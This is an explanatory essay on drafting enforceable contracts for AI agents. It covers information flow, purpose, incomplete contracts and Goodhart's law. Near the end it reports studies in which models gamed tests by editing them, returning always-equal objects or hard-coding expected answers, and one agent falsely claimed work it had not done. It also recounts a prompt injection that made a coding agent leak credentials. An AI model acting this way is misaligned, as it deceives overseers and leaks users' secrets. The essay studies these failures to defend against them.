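A principal can reduce this effect by having the agent write unrelated emails in a separate session that never opens the payroll file. The contract can also authorise exceptions, such as letting a trusted program release the total wage bill but no individual salary. Security researchers call this declassification, and deciding who may authorise it is a longstanding problem.

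*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several research directions that might make labels more precise. One is to remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. This compares runs, which a single log cannot do, but testing only some inputs gives an estimate, not a guarantee. Another is to replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. A drafter would then have to decide how much influence to allow.

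The difficulty of checking influence matters in practice. The same paper analyses eleven attacks on real agents and classifies them all as failures to control the flow of information. Its researchers chose and classified the cases themselves, and many involve stolen data, so the count is not evidence of how common such failures are among attacks in general. But the cases suggest that a contract with only amounts and recipients would omit a kind of protection that agents need.

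### Purpose

Privacy rules often limit what someone may use information for. For example, a hospital may let staff open a patient's record only for treatment or billing. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible, with no redundant steps. In a survey, people's use of the word "purpose" matched this definition much more closely than it matched the alternative, that an action is for a purpose if it helps achieve that purpose.

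Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice that he owns. He says that he did so to reach a diagnosis, but he also profits from the referral. An auditor models the situation with probabilities and rewards:

- With a probability of 0.9, the X-ray alone shows the problem.
- With a probability of 0.1, the physician needs the practice's test, which succeeds 80% of the time.
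- A diagnosis is worth 12, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor γ below 1.

Suppose the X-ray showed the problem and the physician sent it anyway. The diagnosis is then worth 12γ² instead of 12γ, or 9.72 instead of 10.8 if γ is 0.9. Someone planning only for treatment would not have sent it, so the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best plan for treatment, but it also fits a plan for profit. The auditor cannot tell from the log which motive the physician had, and Tschantz and colleagues conclude that proving compliance with an "only for treatment" rule is "practically impossible". They consider this a minor loss, because a physician whose actions always fit the best treatment plan is doing the right things even if his motive is wrong.

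The wording of a rule affects what an auditor can prove. Under "only for treatment", the auditor can sometimes prove a violation but almost never compliance. Under "not for profit", the auditor can prove compliance when no profit-seeking plan is consistent with the log, but cannot prove a violation.

Unlike the physician, an AI agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts. This may help an auditor, though Ciliberto and colleagues caution that the value of such evidence depends on how visible and faithfully reported the reasoning is. The definition of purpose also assumes a competent planner. An agent that sends the X-ray needlessly because it misread the image would look the same in the log as one that seeks profit.

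Tschantz and colleagues concentrate on audits after the fact, but their method can also produce terms that a program could check before an action. An organisation that shares medical records could simulate possible uses, see which ones fit a plan for treatment, and turn the results into a working rule. In their example, a physician may read the record of someone who is not a current patient only if a future appointment is highly likely. A drafter could instead require a booked appointment, which the enforcement point could check in the calendar. This stricter rule would block some reading that was for treatment.

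### The semantic gap

Deciding whether a hotel is "suitable for a family" takes judgement that no formula can supply. The contract can name a judge in advance and let the judge's recorded rating stand for suitability, as the travel contract does by requiring at least 7 out of 10. The enforcement point then checks only whether the rating meets that minimum, and the family relies on the judge to have rated the hotel accurately.

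A term such as "do not share customer data" has no direct counterpart at the point where the system checks an agent's request. The request may be a shell command that copies a file or a network packet with encrypted contents, and neither carries a label that identifies customer data. People state a policy at one level of abstraction and the system has to enforce it at another, a mismatch that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the semantic gap.

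Conventional software narrows the gap by dividing the work into layers. An operating system can control which folders a browser may write to but has no information about which website should receive which cookie, so the browser decides that. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level commands, with no layer in between where "customer data" has a fixed meaning. It can also combine tools in ways nobody listed beforehand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend so much on context that formal policy languages cannot express them.

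The location of the enforcement point can therefore determine whether a term is checkable. The website-testing contract permits only GET and HEAD requests. A monitor in the core of the operating system can block connections to the wrong server but, as David and colleagues explain, it cannot distinguish a GET request from any other kind once encryption hides the contents. A monitor inside the tool that composes the request can, because it runs before the encryption. Even then, the guarantee does not cover the meaning of a permitted message. The system can try to detect an attack hidden in the text of an allowed request, but an attacker may be able to evade detection.

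The same gap affects the simple payroll automaton. The word "send" in the rule has to cover every operation by which data can leave. Schneider warned that the drafter must find all of these operations, including any buried deep in the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that needed human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for one routine network command. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to leak credentials through that command. The payroll automaton would also let the credentials out, while following its table correctly, if its definition of "send" omitted that command.

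A drafter can narrow the gap between the contract's wording and the agent's actions by making both more specific. The contract can replace "customer data" with a list of databases and folders, so that storage location determines what counts as customer data. The principal can also withhold the general-purpose shell and offer narrower tools, such as one that sends a named file to a named recipient. Each request then has fields that the enforcement point can compare with the contract. However, the list misses customer details that someone pasted into a meeting note, and an agent without a shell can do fewer jobs.

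A system that translates a principal's plain language into formal rules does so correctly if the wording and the rules lead to the same decision in every possible situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can check this directly, because the wording is ambiguous, and that any automatic comparison would itself be probabilistic. Using a second language model to judge each action avoids the translation but replaces a predictable check with one that an attacker may be able to fool. The paper is a position paper and does not measure how often such judges fail. Its argument is still a good reason for drafters to use numbers, lists and named fields wherever these capture enough of what they mean.

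The following table sorts terms that someone has already written, and cannot help with those that nobody thought to write.

| Kind of term | Example | Can a program check it before the action? | What can replace or support the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount or recipient | Spend at most 200 more; send reports only to the dashboard | Yes, if the request states the amount or recipient correctly | Nothing further needed |
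| Latest time for acting | Make no requests after Friday | Yes, with a reliable clock | Nothing further needed |
| Order of actions | Never send after reading the payroll file | Yes, if the rule covers every way of sending and reading | Narrower tools, which leave fewer ways to send |
| Eventual outcome | Finish the report | No, because stopping a run cannot produce a report | A deadline with a refund; payment only after a test of completion |
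| Influence | Nothing from the payroll file may influence this email | No, because the term compares several possible runs | Labels on data; a ban on sending after reading; a separate session |
| Purpose | Use the record only for treatment | Rarely, because one action can fit several purposes | An audit afterwards; a stricter rule about facts on record, such as a booked appointment |
| Judgement | Book a hotel suitable for a family | Not by formula | The recorded verdict of a judge named in advance |
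| Broad category | Do not share customer data | Only where the data or the request carries a matching label | A list of databases and folders; tools with named fields |

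## Why no contract covers every case

A contract will be incomplete even if a program can check every term in it, because situations will arise that no term addresses. Economists and legal scholars compare incomplete contracts with the ideal of a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show how ordinary agreements fall short of this ideal, using the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise includes no exceptions, but neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

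### Three causes of gaps

Drafters leave gaps because they do not foresee a situation, because writing a term would cost more than it saves, or because whoever enforces the contract could not verify the outcome. The agent that rebooks trips can run into all three problems.

Suppose a strike grounds an airline's short flights, and the airline moves passengers onto trains that it sells under flight numbers. The contract specifies fares, cabins and arrival times, but the drafter never thought of trains. The agent could read "same cabin" as ruling out the train or as not applying to it.

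Some foreseeable cases are not worth the work of specifying. For example, a drafter can easily foresee that a foreign connection may require a transit visa, and could write out every country's rules. But if the company's employees change foreign trips twice a year, that work would save only two phone calls a year. It makes more sense to send every international change to a person, as the sample contract does.

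The principal may also want the traveller to arrive rested enough to negotiate. The traveller will know on landing whether that happened, but the enforcement point has no record that shows it, so it could not check a term about it. Economists would call the traveller's tiredness observable but not verifiable.

Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that parties who expect to learn more later may prefer a contract that they plan to renegotiate, or that a third party will complete, to a full one based on early information. For example, a traveller who does not yet know whether a meeting includes dinner can sensibly leave the return flight open. People also leave gaps for strategic reasons. A supplier may avoid asking for a clause on late delivery because asking would suggest that it may deliver late. Strategic silence matters less for machines, which do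 not bargain over their terms, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a sufficiently strategic system might withhold information to keep its current objective.

### Terms that custom supplies

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018; condensed version 2019) treat a reward function as an incomplete contract between designer and machine. It may value outcomes correctly only in the circumstances the designer considered. Reward functions are incomplete for reasons similar to those that leave contracts between people incomplete. Designers fail to think of side effects, decide that more engineering isn't worth the cost, or want to reward something that nobody yet knows how to put into a learning system.

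The main example comes from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when people put it to use, a vase of water stands in its path. Its reward depends only on the boxes it carries, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, paid by the box with no mention of vases, would walk around it.

She does so because her contract includes implied terms as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, the employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, because nobody would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out. Both sides can predict roughly how a court or their neighbours would fill a gap, so they can reasonably sign a contract with many gaps.

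The robot cannot predict what people would condemn, and it gives their condemnation no weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build a system that can predict what a community would judge wrong and that gives such actions negative weight. They reject giving the system a fixed list of norms, because norms vary so much with place and context that they consider such a list as impossible to write as a complete contract.

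Language models have partly changed this since 2018. In *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the same analysis to these models and observe that their training text carries many signals about norms and values. A current model can explain why a mover should avoid a vase, but its grasp of custom is uneven. Stańczak and colleagues report that existing models mostly reflect Western values, and they imagine an assistant that recommends a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. Customs also change, so a model trained mainly on text from before the COVID pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

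A model that can describe a custom may still not follow it, and unlike the mover, it does not risk losing wages or reputation. The enforcement point does not apply customs, so if a warehouse robot's contract has no term about vases, the enforcement point will allow a path through a vase. Only the agent's training or a person watching can then prevent the damage.

### Conditions, words and wishes

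Researchers in other fields reached similar conclusions. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, was trying to write common-sense knowledge as logical rules. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat must require oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition to add. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy also proposed a way to act despite this problem. A program assumes that the facts it has are all the relevant ones and treats the conclusions it draws from them as conjectures. It can carry out the resulting plan at once, or first look for facts that would change it. An agent that places a hold on a fare is conjecturing that the hold will work, which requires that the airline's system is running, the fare still exists and the traveller's name matches the passport. If one of these conditions fails,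 the agent can often notice and try again, but someone setting a limit on the agent's actions cannot count on a second try, because the first violation may be irreversible.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule can leave a case undecided even when all the facts are known. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear, and examining the toy more closely will not settle the question. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He attributed it partly to lawmakers' ignorance of the future and partly to their unsettled aims. Until the toy car appears, nobody has had to choose between quiet in the park and the pleasure of children who play there.

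A contract can leave open a question that the principal has never settled. Suppose it forbids the agent to publish customer data, and the agent wants to put a chart of regional averages on an internal page that contractors can read. The principal may not have decided whether that counts as publishing customer data, in which case there is no answer for the agent to discover and someone has to decide.

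*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device that produces a specified outcome without understanding it. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds a term ruling out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added term records the user's judgment of one way of getting her out, and a complete set would have to cover every possible way. Those judgments depend on her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

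A language model that correctly predicts the user's verdicts does not refute this. In a 2024 preface, Yudkowsky explains that the story is about the complexity of what a superintelligent system would have to want, and makes no claim about what such a system could understand.

### When to settle the content of a term

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) asks when filling a gap in advance is worth the trouble. He defines a rule as a law whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one whose content is settled afterwards. "Spend at most 200 more" is a rule, and "spend no more than is reasonable" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because people must work out what a standard requires and an adjudicator must then decide each case.

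In a simplified version, let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, and let s and r be the costs of handling one case under the standard and under the rule. With n cases, the rule is cheaper if

n(s − r) > F

Suppose a purchasing manager needs five hours to write a rule for which supplier discounts an agent may accept. Deciding each request personally would take the manager six minutes, while checking it automatically against the rule takes almost no time. The rule saves time once there are more than 50 requests. Agents often handle thousands of similar cases, which favours rules. A full comparison would also count the harm from wrong decisions, both by the rule and by the manager.

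Kaplow treats when a term is settled and how detailed it is as separate questions. A single cap of 200 is a simple rule and a table of caps by route and season is a complicated one, but the drafter sets both in advance. If the cap blocks a sensible ticket that costs 210 more, the drafter may only need a more detailed rule. Replacing the cap with "reasonable" would leave a judge to decide what the drafter could have settled with a table.

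In Kaplow's account, a judge decides what a standard requires after someone has acted, so the person must guess the decision in advance. An agent can often ask its principal before acting. This causes a delay but avoids the guess, provided the agent notices that it needs to ask.

### Do the arguments make the same point?

One way to compare the arguments is to give the drafter a free, complete list of every event that could occur during the job.

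| Argument | What the drafter lacks | What the list of events would change |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen situations | Knowledge of what may happen | It would remove this cause |
| Drafting cost | A reason to spend the time | Little, since writing a term for each event still takes work |
| Unverifiable outcomes | A record that the enforcer can read | Nothing |
| Qualification problem | All the conditions an action needs | It would supply the missing conditions |
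| Open texture | A settled meaning and sometimes a settled aim | Someone would still have to decide the hard cases |
| Hidden complexity of wishes | A short statement of everything the person values | The person would still have to judge each event |

In each argument, a practical list of terms will leave some cases uncovered, but for different reasons. The buyer of the peas already has a view about rotten peas and could write it down if someone raised the matter. Better foresight therefore helps the buyer more than it helps the authority in Hart's park, where nobody has a view yet.

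Kaplow's argument is also weaker than the others in one respect, because it explains only why a sensible drafter leaves open some gaps that more work could close.

### Contracting over payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that failing to foresee events need not make a contract worse. The parties care about events only because of what they gain or lose. If they can assign probabilities to those gains and losses, they can write the contract in terms of them and fill in the physical details later.

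They give a simple example in which a seller will supply one unit of a good. The right good will be worth v to the buyer and the wrong one nothing, but neither party can yet say what the right good will be. The parties agree that the seller will later describe a good, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing. The seller gets paid only for offering the right good, so the contract works even though nobody could describe the good beforehand.

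In more complicated cases, one party may lie about which options exist or what they are worth. Maskin and Tirole design a procedure to prevent this. One party announces the available actions and their payoffs, and the other may challenge the announcement. The announcer pays a large penalty if the challenge succeeds, and the challenger pays if it fails. In a shorter version, one party proposes a single action and the other normally accepts, because the threat of the full procedure deters the proposer from lying.

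Their theorem depends on several conditions:

- The parties can forecast their possible payoffs.
- Both learn afterwards what happened.
- A court can verify whether a given action was possible.
- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate. (A separate theorem allows renegotiation if the parties dislike risk and the penalties can be large.)
- The contract gives the same payoffs in two situations that differ only in ways that do not affect anyone's preferences.

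Maskin and Tirole illustrate the last condition with a worker who makes a widget for a buyer. Hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. The widget comes out blue if the worker worked hard and red if the worker shirked, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, the buyer can agree to pay for a blue widget whatever its quality, and the worker bears no risk. If they cannot, no procedure can get them to reveal the colour later, because it no longer affects what either of them wants. Pay must then depend on quality, so the worker bears some risk because quality is partly a matter of luck.

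The objection started a dispute about foundations. Tirole (1999) describes a tension in the literature between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that they face transaction costs. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, restated the criticism but called the literature's findings valuable. A supplement to a textbook from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku remarks that such procedures are not seen in the real economy. Maskin and Tirole never proposed them for practical use, and they accept that transaction costs matter in reality. They object that economists lack a good theory of parties with limited rationality.

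For an AI agent, the objection holds in an important class of cases. When the airline offers a train, a rebooking agent can follow the model of the sale by describing the option and letting the traveller accept or refuse it. Neither had to foresee trains when they fixed the contract. This works if the agent recognises that it should ask about the train, the traveller can judge the option from the description, and there is time for an answer.

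The general procedure is hard to apply to AI agents. It relies on penalties, and a fine does not deter an agent that has no money, although the company that supplies the agent can lose its fee, as in the travel agency's contract. The procedure also requires the principal to learn what happened, but a principal who delegates may see only the agent's summary. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result holds when one side knows more than the other, but they do not prove it. The theorem covers only the contracting parties' payoffs, so it leaves out the harm to a customer whose data the agent leaks.

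The first condition causes the most trouble. A principal who never imagined that a rebooking could cancel the return flight has assigned no probability to that loss. The theorem covers parties who cannot describe the event, but only if they assign a probability to the loss it would cause.

Maskin and Tirole point out that their last condition fails in the standard economic model of a principal and an agent, where the worker's pay depends on results. It fails there because the principal must motivate a person who dislikes effort and risk, which may not apply to software. The widget example still has a practical lesson, because evidence of how an agent worked resembles the widget's colour. If a principal wants to know whether the agent consulted the current travel policy before holding a fare, the contract should require a record of the check from the start, since asking the agent afterwards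 is a poor substitute.

### Limiting harm without describing everything of value

Another objection is that a contract doesn't need to include everything people value, even though nobody can write all of it down. The device in Yudkowsky's story can use any physical means, so a list of forbidden means would never end. An intent contract can list the permitted means instead. The rebooking agent's contract has no term about gas mains, but the agent can't blow up a building with the few permissions it has.

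Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, because his post distinguishes genies for which no wish is safe from genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent." An enforcement point can limit an agent's power but not its intelligence.

The objection therefore holds for harms that require a tool the agent does not have, but it weakens as permissions widen. An agent that may run any shell command or send any message can cause harm in many ways the drafter never pictured, and even an agent with narrow permissions may still be able to cause harm within the written terms.

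A limit also needs some account of what counts as harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield test a general limit, "minimize impact", on the box-carrying robot. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, a robot that slows down to protect the vase does more harm than one that breaks it. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery, breaking it may do more harm than slowing down. A precise limit such as "never break anything" would be easier to apply but would still delay the equipment.

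Whether a principal can accept such mistakes depends on how much harm results when the agent does nothing. If a rebooking agent refuses too often, people have to make their own phone calls, so a tight contract is a reasonable choice. In the hospital, a refusal can injure someone, so limits alone are not enough. The principal also has to state priorities among outcomes, which is part of the task that, according to the objection, a principal could avoid.

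### Which gaps a drafter can close

A principal can close a gap by adding to the contract if they already have an answer and can express it in facts that the enforcement point can read. For example, one extra line settles whether the agent may book a domestic flight in a different cabin, which the sample contract left off both its lists. By Kaplow's comparison, a rule that takes an afternoon to write is worth writing for a question that comes up daily, but may not be for one that comes up once a year.

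If the principal can foresee a question but cannot usefully answer it yet, the contract should close the gap by naming a judge and stating what the agent does while it waits for a decision. Examples are the chart of regional averages, the phrase "suitable for a family", and the foreign trips that were too rare to justify a rule.

The judge also needs enough information. Economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, cited by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to make the decision effective. A manager who sees only "Approve this action?" has the right to refuse but little basis for refusing. The judge should also have to answer explicitly. The device in Yudkowsky's story treats any outcome in which the user presses its regret button as extremely bad, but a burning beam kills the user before anyone can press it. A contract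 that counts silence as approval has a similar weakness, because the judge may be asleep or may never have received the question.

Some gaps remain because nobody can list them beforehand. Before the strike, no one at the company could have written a term about trains or named a person to decide about them. The contract can still assign authority over whatever it leaves out. Economists who study incomplete contracts reached a similar conclusion about property. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise it, someone must have the authority to decide what a contract does not, and for an asset that person is the owner. In an intent contract, the principal can keep that authority by denying every action that the terms do not permit.

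That default catches an unforeseen situation only if it leads the agent to request an action the contract doesn't permit. If the contract permits holds only on flights and the enforcement point can tell that the ticket is for a train, the agent has to ask. But suppose the airline has changed its system so that a new hold cancels the traveller's existing ticket. The agent requests an ordinary hold on a domestic flight in the same cabin that costs 150 more. Every check passes, and the traveller loses the original seat. Afterwards, the drafter can add a term that requires confirmation that the old ticket will remain valid.

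## What an agent can do wrong while keeping to the contract

The traveller who lost a seat was unlucky, because the agent had no reason to prefer a hold that cancelled the old ticket. But an agent that searches for the best option can run into gaps in the contract far more often than chance would suggest. Suppose 200 fares pass every check in the rebooking contract, and one is the cheapest only because the airline left a compulsory baggage charge out of the listed price. An agent that picks a fare at random has a 1 in 200 chance of choosing that one, while an agent told to find the cheapest fare is certain to choose it.

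This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The listed fare is a reasonable proxy for what a trip costs until an agent uses it to choose trips.

### When pursuing a partial goal makes things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who always prefers more of each of L attributes of the world, but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the robot can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

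If the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would improve its score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

This outcome may be tolerable if the lowest possible values are not very low. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Take any level of utility u, however bad. Pursuing the incomplete objective eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

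- For every level of utility, the states that are feasible and worth at least that much to the person form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on u.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. If it fails, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the condition. More exactly, it holds if the value of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that total value and total resource use are sums across attributes and that adding more of an attribute never comes close to using no resources.

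Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system maximises only the first two, total utility rises at first and then falls. Maximising any other pair also ends in a loss.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent schedules ten hours of staff time a week. Staff spend a hours answering customers and b hours checking refunds for errors, and the principal's utility is

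U = ln a + ln b, with a + b ≤ 10

At the start, two tasks have four hours each, and two more hours are unassigned. Utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours given to each task, so going from one hour to two is worth as much as going from four to eight. The best split is five hours each, which gives a utility of 3.22. The principal tells the agent to maximise the time spent answering customers.

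| Hours answering customers | Hours checking refunds | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The agent helps while it is using up the unassigned hours. After that it takes hours from refund checks, and utility falls without limit as b approaches zero. (The logarithm has no value at zero, so the example departs slightly from the model, which assigns a utility to every state, but the reasoning is the same.)

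If the principal now sets a floor of two hours for refund checks, the agent stops at eight and two, where utility is 2.77, the same as before the agent started. A floor of three hours would have given 3.04, and a floor of one hour 2.20. A floor therefore helps only if the drafter knows roughly where the losses begin.

The principal also values the c hours that staff spend training new colleagues, but nobody mentioned this. Utility is now ln a + ln b + ln c, and the three tasks share the ten hours. At the start, staff spend three hours on customers, three on refund checks and two on training, with two unassigned, so utility is 2.89. The agent cuts refund checks only to two hours. It then moves towards eight hours for customers and none for training, and utility again falls without limit as training time approaches zero.

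Once refund checks are down to their two-hour minimum, every further hour for customers has to come from training. The enforcement point detects no violation at any stage, because refund checks never fall below that minimum. The contract fails on adequacy because the agent can keep every term and still end the training.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can gain if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant and its objective values the mentioned attributes as the person does. Any rise in the robot's score is then an equal rise in the person's utility. In the staffing example, refund checks stay at three hours and training at two, so the agent can add only the two unassigned hours to customer service, which gives a utility of 3.40. The robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell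 expect to remain hard to implement reliably.

Alternatively, the person can replace the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person mentions the attributes whose increase would currently be worth most for the resources used, lets the robot make a small change, and then chooses again. The proof assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unmentioned attribute only to gain more of a mentioned one. Without this assumption, the method guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, and the person's safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The robot also must not change the world faster than the person can react.

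Together, the two remedies lead to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and constraint functions. At each step, the principal mentions the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the agent leaves the rest unchanged. In the staffing example, training is the most valuable at first because it has the fewest hours. The principal mentions training and customer service, the agent gives each 3.5 hours, and refund checks stay at three. Utility is then 3.60, and the maximum is 3.61.

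Revising the objective requires the person to know that training matters. In the model, the person can judge every attribute but can mention only a few to the robot at a time. A drafter who has never thought about training cannot mention it in a later round unless someone notices that new staff are struggling. The first remedy does not depend on anyone noticing the problem, so it is more useful for a contract that has to be fixed in advance.

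### Goals, prohibitions and permissions under pressure

The three kinds of term respond differently to an agent that pursues its goal as hard as it can.

| Terms | Staffing example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | Maximise hours answering customers | Refund checks and training both fall towards zero |
| Goal and a prohibition | Never give refund checks less than two hours | Training falls towards zero |
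| Goal and a permission | Assign only the unassigned hours | Refund checks and training keep their hours |

A goal term is a proxy for what the principal wants, and the agent maximises it. The drafter can limit this by setting a target, such as at least five hours for customers, instead of asking for as many as possible. The agent then has no reason to go beyond five, but it can still reach five by cancelling training, because the target does not specify where the hours come from.

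Partial credit can make a goal term worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example in which the stated objective slightly rewards a step on the way to the goal. An agent that maximises its average reward stays at that step indefinitely, collecting the small reward. Reaching the goal brings a much larger reward, but the agent would then receive little for a long time. Similarly, a rebooking contract that gave some credit for each promising fare could produce an agent that keeps searching and never places a hold.

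A prohibition rules out one action and leaves similar ones available. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this with programming tasks whose automated tests contradicted the written description, so an agent could pass only by violating the description. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop and report any that were flawed. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 54% of the impossible tasks on one set of realistic software repairs and 76% on another version of that set.

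Some models simply edited the tests. Others left the tests alone and found another way to pass:

- They returned an object that reports itself equal to anything.
- They counted how often a test had called the program and gave different answers to the same input.
- They recognised the specific test and returned the answer it expected.

Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop the other methods of cheating.

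More thorough wording can greatly reduce cheating. On a simpler set of tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop at flawed tests and not to shape its code around them. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same instructions. Strict wording made much less difference on the realistic repairs, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with it and 66% with looser wording.

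A list of permitted actions also excludes harmful actions that nobody thought of. Zhong and colleagues imposed a similar restriction by hiding the tests from the agents. Cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests would have helped them legitimately. In the staffing example, an agent that may assign only unassigned hours cannot cut training, even though the contract never mentions training. It also cannot cancel training in a week when many complaints would make that sensible.

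Withholding permission to change something protects it only if the permitted actions do not affect it indirectly. If experienced staff had been using the two unassigned hours to help new colleagues, assigning those hours to customers would reduce training, even though the schedule would still show two hours of it.

The loss in completed tasks is smaller if the agent can hand a task back. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human intervention. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the impossible repairs from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a drafter can't assume that every model will use it.

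### Specification gaming

Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. They tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model records sales on the last day of a quarter but has too few valid sales to meet its quota. It can reach the quota by recording a colleague's sale as its own or confirming a sale with too large a discount. Every leading model they tested gamed the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings.

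They also compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair from before and after reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. This training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% after the training. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the models without this training could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

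The experiment also tested instructions that forbade the exact exploit each setting made possible. With these instructions, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in coding tasks with a faulty test. The researchers could write such precise prohibitions because they had designed the loopholes themselves. They expect prohibitions to work less well in real use, where nobody knows all the loopholes.

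The same thing can happen when the test is sound. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in a different programming framework. The task called for a library of components that other developers could reuse, and explicitly ruled out a one-off demonstration. The researchers scored each result with 222 automated tests of how the table behaved. The tests had to run on a demonstration page, because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it.

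Each agent did the task nine times. In three runs, it had no access to the tests. In the other six, it could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read their code. In three of those six, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

Without access to the tests, both agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. One GPT run had access but never used the tests, and passed 161. The other eleven runs with access passed 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. GPT did this in five of its six runs with access, and Claude in two. Claude did it only in runs without the warning about the goal, while GPT did it both with and without the warning.

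The researchers confirmed that a part of a library was unused by disabling it and rerunning the tests. In one GPT run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, disabling that code made 12 of the 29 fail. Another GPT run produced one file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had implemented the reusable parts.

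Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed all of them. It still fits Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, since the result was unintended and scored highly. The study covers only 18 runs of a single task, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is. The four Claude runs with a working library and a perfect score show that access to the tests does not make the behaviour inevitable.

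The written task asked for a library. The agents violated that part of the goal, but no automated test covered it, so a contract that released payment when 221 tests passed would have paid for all seven of these results. The principal could close this gap by also requiring the tests to fail when someone disables the library.

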